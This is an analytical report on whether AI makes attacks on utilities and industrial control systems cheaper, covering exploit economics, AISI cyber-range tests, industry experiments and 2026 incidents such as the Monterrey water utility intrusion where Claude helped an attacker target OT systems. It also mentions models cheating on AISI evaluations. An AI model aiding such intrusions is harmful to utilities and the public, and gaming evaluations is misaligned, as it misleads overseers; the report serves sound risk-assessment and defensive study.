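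North Korea is a partial exception because it steals to raise money, and the profit equation describes that sort of theft quite well. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* estimates that one set of such operations brought in about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

For other states, the main effect of cheaper exploits may be on how many operations they can run at once. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that the limits have mostly been human. Analysts can study only so many targets, operators can write only so many exploits, a team can manage only a few campaigns at a time, and replacing a used tool takes a while. Cheaper exploits directly ease the limits on writing exploits and replacing tools. A state with the same budget and staff could then prepare operations against more targets, or quickly replace an exploit after the victim patches the flaw.

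Bahrami and colleagues go further and argue that AI could let cyber attacks rival bombing by causing damage faster than the victim can repair it. Their own historical cases give this limited support. Russia's cyber attacks at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine were small in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly. Where cyber operations did help on the battlefield, the attacker was much stronger than the victim and also used conventional forces. Several of the contributors work for companies that sell AI security products or build AI tools for attack, so they have some interest in a dramatic forecast. It is more plausible that states will run more operations at once than that those operations will be decisive.

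### The costs that remain

Suppose an operation against a plant costs 1,000 units, with 400 spent on exploit work and 600 on gaining access, learning how the plant works and running the operation. (These numbers are also invented.) If AI cuts the cost of exploit work by 90 per cent, to 40, the total falls to 640, a saving of 36 per cent. Even if exploits were free, the attacker would still spend 600.

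A state with a budget of 10,000 could previously afford ten such operations and can now afford 15. This increase is serious for defenders, but far smaller than one might expect from a tenfold fall in exploit prices.

The saving is smaller still when an attacker can reuse one exploit. If the same exploit works at ten plants, and each plant needs its own 600 units of other work, the whole campaign takes 6,400 units. Cutting the exploit work by 90 per cent brings that to 6,040, a saving of less than 6 per cent. Reducing exploit work therefore matters most to an attacker who needs a new exploit for each target, as with unusual equipment. Attackers could already spread that work across many targets when thousands of sites used the same product.

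Pesoli and colleagues stress that attackers choose the cheapest reliable way in, which may be a stolen password, a deceived employee or a flaw the owner never patched. They note that stolen credentials were behind 22 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 report, slightly more than exploited flaws. Suppose a stolen login costing 100 units would do the same job as the 400-unit exploit. The operation would then already cost 700 units, and an exploit at 40 units would save only 60.

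The weak assumption in this arithmetic is that the other costs stay at 600 units, because AI can help with much of that work too. A report by the security company Check Point, quoted by Defense One (2026), describes intrusions that span dozens of targets at once, with AI doing the operational work between human check-ins. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and the quoted passage doesn't say how many there have been, but a shift toward AI doing more of this work is plausible. If AI also cut the other costs by a third, the total in the first example would fall to 440 units.

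How far those costs can fall probably depends on the target. Writing a convincing email or sorting through stolen documents is the same kind of work everywhere, but every plant is different, and much of what an attacker would need to know about one may not be on any computer. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) argues that attack and defence both become easier as an organisation gets better at managing complex technology, and harder as the technology grows more complex. By that reasoning, an attacker who buys a cheap exploit for an industrial system has only a small part of what they need.

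### When defenders find the same flaws

Defenders can run the same AI models on the same software as attackers, and the argument so far has left out their savings. Pesoli and colleagues use the word *bugonomics* for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. For years the highest visible prices were for secret exploits that governments and brokers bought to use against others. Pesoli and colleagues think AI changes this market mainly by making defensive work cheaper. A software maker can now afford to search all its code, build a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious, and draft a fix.

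Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out what happens when both sides search harder. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If each side searches at random, the attacker can expect to end up with

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, because the fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, and both sides finding ten, the attacker has nine that the defender doesn't know about. When both find 50, the attacker has 25. After that point the number falls, and when both sides find everything it reaches zero. More searching helps attackers at first and defenders later.

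Garfinkel and Dafoe add that different AI tools might find many of the same flaws, which would further help defenders because a flaw that both sides know about is no longer a zero-day. They judged the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. Their argument that automation favours defenders in the long term depends on defenders finding most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear, but AI-written code may be adding flaws quickly.

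The formula also treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. The "defender" here is everyone with an interest in patching, from the software maker to the water company, but even after the maker finds a flaw, the water company stays vulnerable until it installs the fix. The table compares the original formula with a version in which owners install only half of the fixes.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if owners install every fix | Usable by the attacker if owners install half the fixes |
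|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If owners install every fix, the attacker's supply of flaws peaks and then disappears, but if they install only half, it keeps growing for as long as both sides keep searching. Some of the flaws in the right-hand column are known vulnerabilities, but they work just as well on an unpatched machine. The practical difference is smaller than the difference in the numbers, because an attacker often needs only one good flaw and gains little from the fiftieth. Still, the numbers show why a discovery that protects an up-to-date browser may not make an old industrial controller any safer.

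A published fix can increase the risk to owners who don't install it. Murphy and Stone explain that attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, and that AI makes this much quicker. One of the two exploited several serious published flaws within hours, using an AI model from 2024 and publicly available information.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier reaches a similar view from a more optimistic starting point. He expects AI to favour defenders in new software, which makers can check and repair before release. He is less confident about old software, some of which is unmaintained or can't be patched, and he considers the software in power grids, pipelines and chemical plants particularly vulnerable. If defenders can find flaws in such systems but can't reliably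 fix them, he expects attackers to concentrate there.

Owners who can't patch can still put more obstacles in the way. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well layers of defence hold up against a flood of attempts. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and the attacker makes N independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

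1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If a target has ten layers of defence that each fail 43 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is about one in 1,000. If the attacker makes 50 attempts, adding three equally weak layers keeps that chance about the same. Each further tenfold increase in attempts requires roughly three more layers.

Layered defense is a good answer to the worry that AI will allow more attacks, but only if the layers fail independently. One stolen administrator's password may get an attacker through several at once. A small utility that has two or three working layers today would also have to build most of the others from scratch, with the same few staff who are already behind on patching.

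### Secret flaws with a shorter life

An attacker who found a zero-day could once assume it would stay secret, perhaps for years. AI makes that risky to assume, because anyone with a similar model may find the same flaw a week later. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) calls such a flaw a "half-day": it still works, but so many AI models are searching the same software that its holder has to assume it won't last. She runs an offensive security research company and describes a market in which buyers can no longer be confident that what they buy is exclusive.

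This lowers the value of an exploit while AI lowers its cost. An exploit that may stop working within months is a poor investment for a state that wants to keep a way into a power company for a future crisis. But the effect on risk is mixed. d'Antoine expects buyers to use half-days quickly, while they still work, so a shorter life could encourage attackers to act sooner instead of saving exploits. Schneier adds that flaws too subtle for AI to find easily should become more valuable, and a state that has one would still have good reason to save it.

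Half-days also occur mostly in popular software, where people search hardest for flaws. In old industrial equipment, even a published flaw can stay useful for years, and d'Antoine makes a similar point about any product whose maker never issues a fix. An attacker who wants lasting access to a utility with outdated equipment may not need an undisclosed flaw.

### Arrest and retaliation

Cheaper exploits don't reduce the punishment for attackers who are caught. Murphy and Stone list several reasons attackers have held back in the past. Police have arrested people responsible for damaging attacks, sometimes while they were travelling abroad, and governments that tolerate hackers at home still press them to avoid causing an international incident. The expected punishment is a further deterrent to every attack, and it is probably greater for attacking a power company than a chain of shops, because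 governments take more interest.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives this objection some support. It modelled nine kinds of attack, including sabotage of a small and a large infrastructure site, and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change, partly because more attempts raise the risk of detection by the police. But the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios came from AI models playing the part of experts. In the one scenario where human experts also took part, their estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than those from the AI models. The study presents its results as illustrations, not forecasts.

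Murphy and Stone expect deterrence to weaken. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as reused code, working hours and the way they name files, and an AI model that writes new code around the clock leaves fewer of these clues. Murphy and Stone also doubt that attackers can reliably restrain themselves, because nobody can predict the damage. The criminals who attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 said they had not meant to cause fuel shortages. With more attackers, and less experienced ones, such misjudgements should become more common.

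States face retaliation instead of arrest, and Lohn's earlier survey, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), counts the risk of escalation among the defenders' advantages. Cheaper exploits do little to change that risk. A government that fears retaliation for blacking out a rival's cities has the same reason to hold back whether the exploit costs $5,000 or $5 million, unless it believes nobody will be able to prove who did it.

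## What AI models have managed against industrial systems in tests

Cheap exploits are more dangerous if AI models can also carry out the rest of an attack, including the parts that involve industrial equipment. Researchers have tested this on simulated networks, a single real controller and a laboratory factory, and have asked models for written plans. Results improved quickly during 2026, but none of these tests took place in a working plant.

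### AISI's two simulated networks

A *cyber range* is a simulated network built to test attackers or defenders. AISI built two of them to see whether an AI model could carry out a whole attack by itself. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's office network and takes 32 steps to complete, from scouting to full control. AISI's estimates of how long a human expert would need range from 14 to 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system and takes seven steps.

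*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the office range, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker could get further just by spending more. The industrial range was much harder. The most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third.

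In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the office range, in three of ten attempts. It failed the industrial range, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that this does not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range. A newer version of the model then became the first to complete the industrial range, in three of ten attempts, and completed the office range in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

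Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with any true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. But earlier models had never got beyond three steps, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

The same success rate would also be less useful to an attacker at a real plant, where there may be no chance to retry. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts in a range use only computing time, but at a plant the first failure might alert the operators or crash a device.

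AISI's ranges are also easier than most real networks in other ways. The model starts with access to a small network that has no active defenders, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended office systems once someone had given it access.

Later models have done better on the office range. The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, quotes a July result showing that Claude Opus 5 completed it in eight of ten attempts. Anthropic has since reported that its Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber evaluations it published for that model. AISI's summaries of its later work don't mention the industrial range, so the three in ten from May could well understate what the best models can now do there.

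### A better-protected office network

In December AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which, despite its name, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power company. A security firm helped build it, and no route was planted for the attacker to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

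AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The network's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the latest updates were missing. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the model skip a break-in that the designers had intended it to carry out. In July AISI had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model that completes a range hasn't always carried out the intended attack. A real attacker would also take an unintended shortcut, but a real network might not have one.

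These results matter to a power station or waterworks because most intruders reach the plant network through the office network. Office computers had also stopped the early version of Mythos Preview on the industrial range, and models have since become much better at that part of the attack. These results come from a test with no industrial equipment, so they don't show what models would do once they reached the plant network.

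### One exploit on one real controller

In September 2026, the security company Forescout ran a narrower test on real equipment. Its researchers had earlier written an exploit for one industrial controller, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar controller with the same known vulnerability. Claude had the old exploit, a copy of the second controller's software and the device itself to test on.

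Claude succeeded with a lot of help from the researchers, who had to steer it away from dead ends, correct false leads and explain parts of the controller's software. They also had to switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6. The final stage of development took eight hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Most of that time went on a single obstacle specific to the new device. After getting past it, Claude produced two working demonstrations in 12 minutes.

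The $536 figure covers only the computing for the last stage, not the full cost of an industrial exploit. It leaves out the earlier sessions, the researchers' time and the work that produced the original exploit. If an expert had spent three eight-hour days on the project at $100 an hour (invented figures), labour would have added $2,400. Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI.

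When the researchers asked for a more capable version that would give an attacker lasting control, one of Claude's attempts permanently destroyed the controller, and the owner would have needed a spare. This would have been a failure for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden for a year, but it might have been acceptable to one who only wanted to stop production.

Forescout sells security for industrial devices, so its recommendation that owners take hard-to-exploit flaws more seriously suits its business. Its account is still fairly restrained, since it expects most attackers to prefer easier methods for now. They can often misuse a controller's ordinary functions without any exploit.

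The experiment is probably an outdated measure of what AI can do. Opus 4.6 was far weaker than Mythos Preview at exploiting the Firefox browser, so a newer model might have needed far less help with the controller too. But nobody has published a repeat, and skill with browser software may not transfer fully to an industrial device, where the attacker usually can't read the source code or watch the program run.

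### Attack plans on paper

In October 2026 another security company, Frenos, tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out a sequence of steps to reach a set goal. Sabin reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 required a complete plan.

Three models produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. The others did far worse, including three that Frenos considered among the most advanced, which succeeded in between 17.9 and 31.9 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2 per cent and the best American open-weight model 5.2 per cent.

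Frenos didn't name any of the models, which makes these figures hard to interpret. An open-weight model beat three of the most advanced ones, which is odd because open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by some months. The advanced models may have refused more often, or the task may depend on something other than general ability. Without the names, outsiders can't check either explanation or tell whether the three best planners are available to the public. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers had used a fairly simple set-up and better tools might have raised the scores. Like Forescout, Frenos sells security for industrial systems and benefits if their owners are worried.

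The models also never had to carry out the plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces a sound plan 90 per cent of the time and that each of its seven steps works 80 per cent of the time in practice. The whole attack would then succeed in about 19 per cent of attempts. Planning from supplied information is also easier than planning from what an intruder could find out, which may be incomplete or wrong.

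That calculation assumes that one failed step ends the attack. Models can often recover from a failure, as the consulting company Booz Allen found when it let them act on real equipment.

### A factory in a laboratory

Booz Allen built a stand-in for a manufacturing plant in its laboratory in Virginia. It had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a supervisory control system, sensors, a motor drive and a robot arm, arranged in separate zones like those of a working factory. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI models met all eight goals the company set for them. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took control of it and moved it.

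The operators told the models only where the network's boundaries lay and gave them no engineering documents or advice about industrial equipment. One model still worked out that a device protected the electrical equipment against faults and was critical to safety. In one run, a model got from the outer edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

Firewalls, segmentation and protective software slowed the models down or flagged their activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The models often found another way, but they had time to look for one. They also had to wait for a person to approve any action with a physical effect, so the test can't show how an unsupervised model would behave at that point.

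Much of the models' success came from using default passwords and the equipment's ordinary functions, as a skilled engineer might have done. The test is therefore a better guide to carelessly maintained plants, of which there are many, than to well-run ones. The models' methods also suggest that AI mainly helped by doing in a single run what used to take several specialists days. Booz Allen sells AI-based cyber defences, according to ExecutiveBiz, so it has the same interest in alarming results as the other two companies.

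Before publishing *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen had argued that testing models in isolation underestimates the danger, because a weaker model with good tools can still do harm. The study tested 18 American and Chinese models against an office network and scored them on actions confirmed by the network's logs, not on the models' own reports. This standard is more demanding than requiring a convincing plan, and it would suit industrial tests well, ideally with records of what happened to the physical process.

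### What real plants have that the tests lack

The best argument that plants are safer than these results suggest is that planned damage requires knowledge of the industrial process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery. In one, an intruder destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, which required an understanding of refrigeration. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Kaspersky's researchers described many other attempts to tamper with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

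The tests hardly measure this kind of knowledge. Moving a robot arm shows that a model can control it, but a saboteur would also need to know which movement would ruin the product or injure someone, and whether a guard or sensor would stop the arm first.

Safety systems are another obstacle, and the tests have largely not examined them. None of the published results shows a model defeating the separate safety system of a full-scale process. In an earlier staged scenario, Forescout's researchers showed how an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge. This took considerable expertise and effort, and they advised most owners not to rank such attacks among their main concerns. Mechanical protection, such as a relief valve, is even harder to defeat through software.

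Detection may matter most, because it gives people a chance to intervene. The median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team time to notice something. At a small utility with no night staff, however, 15 hours could pass before anyone looked. Booz Allen's fastest reported run took 16 minutes, which is probably too short for people to respond unless something automatic slows the attacker first.

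The speed of recent progress is one reason to think these gaps are closing. In February the best models rarely completed two of the seven steps in AISI's industrial range, and by May one model could complete all seven. If office systems were the main obstacle, later models have probably improved further.

AI may also be starting to supply the missing knowledge. Help Net Security points to an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in which Claude identified an industrial connection the attacker hadn't known about, though the attempt to get through it failed. Kaspersky expects public models to gradually gain more information about industrial equipment as companies ask for help with it. This is speculative, since it depends on whether developers train on those conversations. But models can already draw on a lot of general engineering from textbooks and manuals, and an intruder who has stolen a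 plant's drawings could use a model to process thousands of pages in an afternoon.

Some attacks have also failed for reasons that AI could easily fix. A sabotage program aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a coding error before it reached the part meant to do damage, which its developers had left unfinished. Help Net Security presents the program as an example of missing industrial knowledge, but current models are good at finding such coding errors, so the case is weaker evidence for a lasting barrier than it looks.

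The knowledge gap probably still protects most plants from precise, planned damage, but much less from ordinary disruption. General engineering knowledge is becoming easy to get, while the details of a particular plant still have to come from that plant. Safety systems and mechanical limits don't get weaker as models improve, although a model might get better at finding mistakes in how engineers have set them up. Of these defenses, detection varies most between plants, because it depends on whether the owner has paid for somebody to watch for attacks.

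A more informative test would combine three elements that researchers have so far mostly tested separately: defenders who respond in real time, a realistic simulation of a physical process with its own safety system, and a score based on what happened to that process. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and Zero Energy only partly meets this description. The test should also count accidents. If a model destroyed a controller while trying to take it over quietly, the attacker would consider that a failure, but the plant would still have lost the controller.

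## Known attacks on utilities in which AI was used

Attackers don't publish their results, so the use of AI in actual attacks on utilities is much less documented than its use in tests. Investigators state outright that attackers used AI in two cases from 2026: an intrusion at a Mexican water utility and a campaign against industrial controllers in the United States. Commentators have also connected AI, on weaker evidence, with attacks on American waterworks and a British power plant that year.

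### The water utility in Monterrey

In January 2026 an intruder got into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. The same attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records.

Much more is known about this case than about most intrusions, because researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. They asked Dragos to examine the part that concerned the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what its analysts found in more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

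The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and repair the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long, and Claude kept revising it when parts of it failed in use. Another program went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos saw nothing new in the techniques, which came from public sources, but it thinks AI cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours.

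While searching a water utility's office network, Claude found a server that links the utility's control systems to its office computers. The attacker hadn't asked about industrial equipment, but Claude identified the server's purpose and recommended it as a priority target within hours of getting access to the network. Claude then made two automated attempts to guess the password. Both failed, and the attacker moved on to steal data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached any control system or could see into the industrial side of the utility, so the known harm is limited to stolen data.

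Nobody has identified the attacker. Dragos found no link to any group it already tracked, and the main clue is that the attacker consistently used Spanish. Neither Dragos' public summary nor the SecurityWeek article includes a response from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new industrial capability but make OT more visible to intruders already in the office network. It also says it has not seen attackers use AI that carries out industrial attacks by itself. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice to watch those networks more closely suits its business. That interest also gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger, which makes its restrained findings more believable.

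But the claim about capability may already be out of date, because the Monterrey campaign is good evidence only of what an attacker could do with the models of early 2026. When it ended, about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, even the best models could rarely build a working exploit. By May, a model had completed AISI's simulated industrial attack.

The claim about visibility will probably stay true for longer, and visibility affects which utilities attackers target. Many intruders want data or money and would pass over an industrial server because they don't know what it is. An experienced specialist would probably have recognised this one without help, but Claude's advice mattered because the attacker, as far as Dragos could tell, knew very little about OT. If models give the same advice to every such intruder, more people will try to enter industrial systems, including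 some who never set out to attack a utility. In Monterrey, though, a password was enough to keep the attacker out.

### The campaign against American controllers

The August warning about AI-written scripts came after months of attacks on the same kind of equipment. The US has alleged that in a similar campaign in 2023, CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-affiliated group, compromised at least 75 devices in several infrastructure sectors, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). AI models could do far less then, so attackers evidently don't need today's models to run a campaign like this.

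Attacks resumed in 2026, when the US was at war with Iran. In April, six US agencies warned that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting controllers in several sectors since at least March. Briefly's *Iran-linked hackers disrupt operations at US critical infrastructure sites* quotes the agencies as saying that this caused "operational disruption and financial loss", a description of the damage that does not mention AI. Briefly also reports that a security firm had found 5,219 controllers from a single maker exposed to the internet, so the attackers had many easy targets.

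TrendAI's *UK power facility cyberattack shutdown* notes that the six agencies updated their warning in July. By then the attackers were targeting controllers from several makers, according to Greig's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026).

A wave of attacks on water and wastewater utilities began on 27 July, according to SecurityBuzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings*. Greig reports that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states disclosed intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian attackers. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) reports that in some towns the attackers affected the water pressure and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution, but describes the disruption so far as limited.

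The warning about AI-written scripts that NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued on 19 August extended well beyond the water sector. The agencies list manufacturing, energy, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities among the sectors the attackers targeted most. The attackers looked for exposed controllers that ran old software or were poorly protected. The agencies warn that some owners may not know they have exposed controllers, because an outside contractor set up the connection.

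The attackers had also read data from controllers and written data to them, which the agencies think may have been a test or preparation for a later attack. An attacker who can write to a controller could change how a machine behaves. The agencies say the possible consequences include damaged equipment and injured workers, but they don't report that any machine had stopped or malfunctioned.

It is debatable how close this came to real damage. Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, has a commercial reason to stress the danger. He told Greig that the activity was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". Assante and Lee took nearly the opposite view, but both can be right about different kinds of harm. An attacker who can already write to a pump's controller may be able to stop the pump with little extra work,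 whereas planned damage to the whole plant would still take much more.

### Where AI use is stated and where it is supposed

The five agencies state plainly that AI generated the scripts, and say this "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs. They give no measurements, and the main text of the warning doesn't explain how they know that AI wrote the code. By contrast, Google listed the signs of AI in the code when it reported a criminal zero-day exploit in May. The agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish. Their claim has the backing of all five and is quite plausible, since current models can easily write a script for a published flaw.

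The connection between these scripts and the attacks on the water utilities is much less certain. Sabin links the two because the scripts target a type of controller that played a key part in the water attacks. That is a reasonable basis for suspicion, but thousands of sites use the same controllers, and more than one group may be attacking them. To show that AI helped to disrupt a town's water, investigators would have to find one of the scripts, or traces of it, at a utility that was hit. The published accounts of the water attacks don't mention any such evidence.

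Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or work through its technical manuals before they could attack it. AI can now shorten that study. But Sabin also notes that suspected Iranian hackers had been studying American infrastructure and its controllers for years. They were therefore among the attackers who least needed such help. It would matter more to a group new to industrial equipment.

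Iran's role is uncertain too. The April and July warnings concerned Iranian-affiliated attackers, but the August warning names no attacker. No agency has combined the three into a claim that Iran used AI to attack American water systems. Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, warned against assuming that Iran was behind the water attacks or the one in Britain, because another country could imitate Iranian methods. "It's probably Iran. But probably isn't enough in geopolitics," Lee wrote, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*.

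### The British power plant

On 22 August the Telegraph reported that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Stan (2026) writes in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* that the Telegraph's reporters believed this was the first time hackers linked to Tehran had closed such a facility in the UK.

The British government has confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson said an incident had affected "a small-scale energy generator" and that the wider energy system was never at risk. Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) reports that Michael Shanks, the energy minister, called the generator "tiny" and said nobody lost power. The government has not named the plant or blamed anyone. The four-day figure and the Iranian connection come from the press, and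 SecurityWeek points out that almost everything publicly known comes from the single Telegraph report.

Press reports describe a gas-fired "peaker", a plant that runs for short periods when the grid needs extra power. LevelBlue's *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat* gives its capacity as about 15 megawatts. Many such plants run for only a few hours a week, so this one may have lost very little generation in its four days offline. If it normally ran for five hours a week (an invented figure), the average loss would be about three hours of generation, or roughly 43 megawatt-hours.

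The plant was also too small to fall under Britain's mandatory rules for reporting cyber incidents, according to a government source quoted by SecurityBuzz. Similar attacks on other small generators could go unrecorded if their owners don't report them. This plant's owner apparently did report the attack. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* says that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that deals with cyber attacks, received a report.

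Nobody has said publicly how the attackers got in, which systems they reached or why the plant stopped. The reason it stopped matters most for judging what the attackers could do. They may have disabled the control equipment, or the owner may have shut the plant down as a precaution. Ginter and colleagues found that the two have historically been about equally common. The plant may have stayed offline for four days because it was badly damaged, because it was short of staff, or because a careful owner was in no hurry to restart a plant that rarely runs.

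The National's *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (2026) names CyberAv3ngers, the group accused of the 2023 campaign, as the suspected attacker. Mueller told Sabin with "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents, but acknowledged that key details were missing, including the type of plant and the devices involved.

Neither the government nor SecurityWeek reported that AI played any part. The case is discussed in connection with AI mostly because it came to light three days after the August warning and Sabin covered both in one article. Even if the same attackers hit the American waterworks and had AI-written scripts, they might not have used those scripts in Britain. Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* treats the case as a low-effort attack of a kind that a few basic defences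 can prevent. If that is right, the attackers had little need of AI, but the assessment is partly a guess because the way they got in has not been made public.

### Whether AI has caused physical disruption

Investigators state that the attackers used AI in one group of these cases, and the attacks had a physical effect in the other group.

| Attack in 2026 | Reported effect on operations | Role of AI |
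|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January | None | Stated, from the attacker's own files |
| US controllers, from March | Operational disruption and financial loss | Not stated |
| British power plant, July | Reportedly four days offline | Not stated |
| US water utilities, from late July | Changes in pressure and precautionary advice to boil water in some towns | Supposed, from the type of controller |
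| US controllers, August warning | None | Stated by five agencies |

None of these public accounts links AI to a physical disruption. In the two cases where investigators say attackers used AI, it helped with the early stages. It wrote tools in both, and at Monterrey it also identified a target the attacker had not been looking for. Those stages became faster and covered more systems, but the attackers are not known to have gone on to disrupt anything.

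AI could have helped in any of the disruptive attacks without leaving public evidence, so the lack of such evidence is a weaker sign of AI's harmlessness than it may seem. Dragos could describe Claude's role in detail only because Gambit Security had recovered so much of the attacker's material, and investigators seldom recover that much. An AI-written script works like any other, and a small waterworks may not keep the records needed to find out who or what wrote it. At the British plant, even the method of entry has not been made public.

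There is also some evidence that AI made little difference to the attacks that caused disruption. The 2023 campaign compromised at least 75 devices, while the attacks of summer 2026 hit somewhat more than 30 water utilities. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one utility can have many controllers, but they don't suggest a large increase in scale. Exposed, poorly protected controllers were already easy targets before AI models could write scripts. If AI changed the outcome, it probably helped the attackers prepare faster or try more sites, but the published figures don't measure either.

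In November, Britain's NCSC judged it highly likely that ransomware involving AI-powered malware would hit the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). The NCSC knew about the July shutdown when it described an AI-powered attack as a future event, which weakly suggests that it had not found AI behind the shutdown. The inference is weak because the forecast concerns ransomware and the NCSC may not count such a small plant as critical infrastructure.

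Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expected an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that attackers will work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, with much the same goals. This fits what Dragos saw at Monterrey and what the five US agencies described in August.

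The forecast may also come true without being very informative. Attackers increasingly use AI to write ordinary code, as other programmers do, so most attacks on utilities will soon involve AI in some way. An attack would be more informative if it disrupted a plant and the attackers clearly lacked the skill to do so without AI. The intruder at Monterrey, who seems to have known almost nothing about industrial systems, came closest to meeting these conditions but never got past the login page.

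## Whether many parts of a power grid could be attacked at once

Engineers design power grids to cope with losing a power station, so an attacker who shuts down one small generator, as in Britain in July 2026, is unlikely to cut off anyone's power. To black out a country, attackers would have to disable many sites at nearly the same time and then stop them from recovering. The closest example is Poland in December 2025, where attackers struck more than 30 energy sites in one day, but no customer lost power or heat.

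### How a grid stays up

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must at every moment produce almost exactly as much as customers are using. If one power station suddenly stops, the generators still connected slow down slightly, and automatic controls respond within seconds by raising output elsewhere. The extra power comes from reserves, such as batteries, plants running below full output and plants that can start quickly. Operators keep these reserves because large power stations sometimes break down even without an attack.

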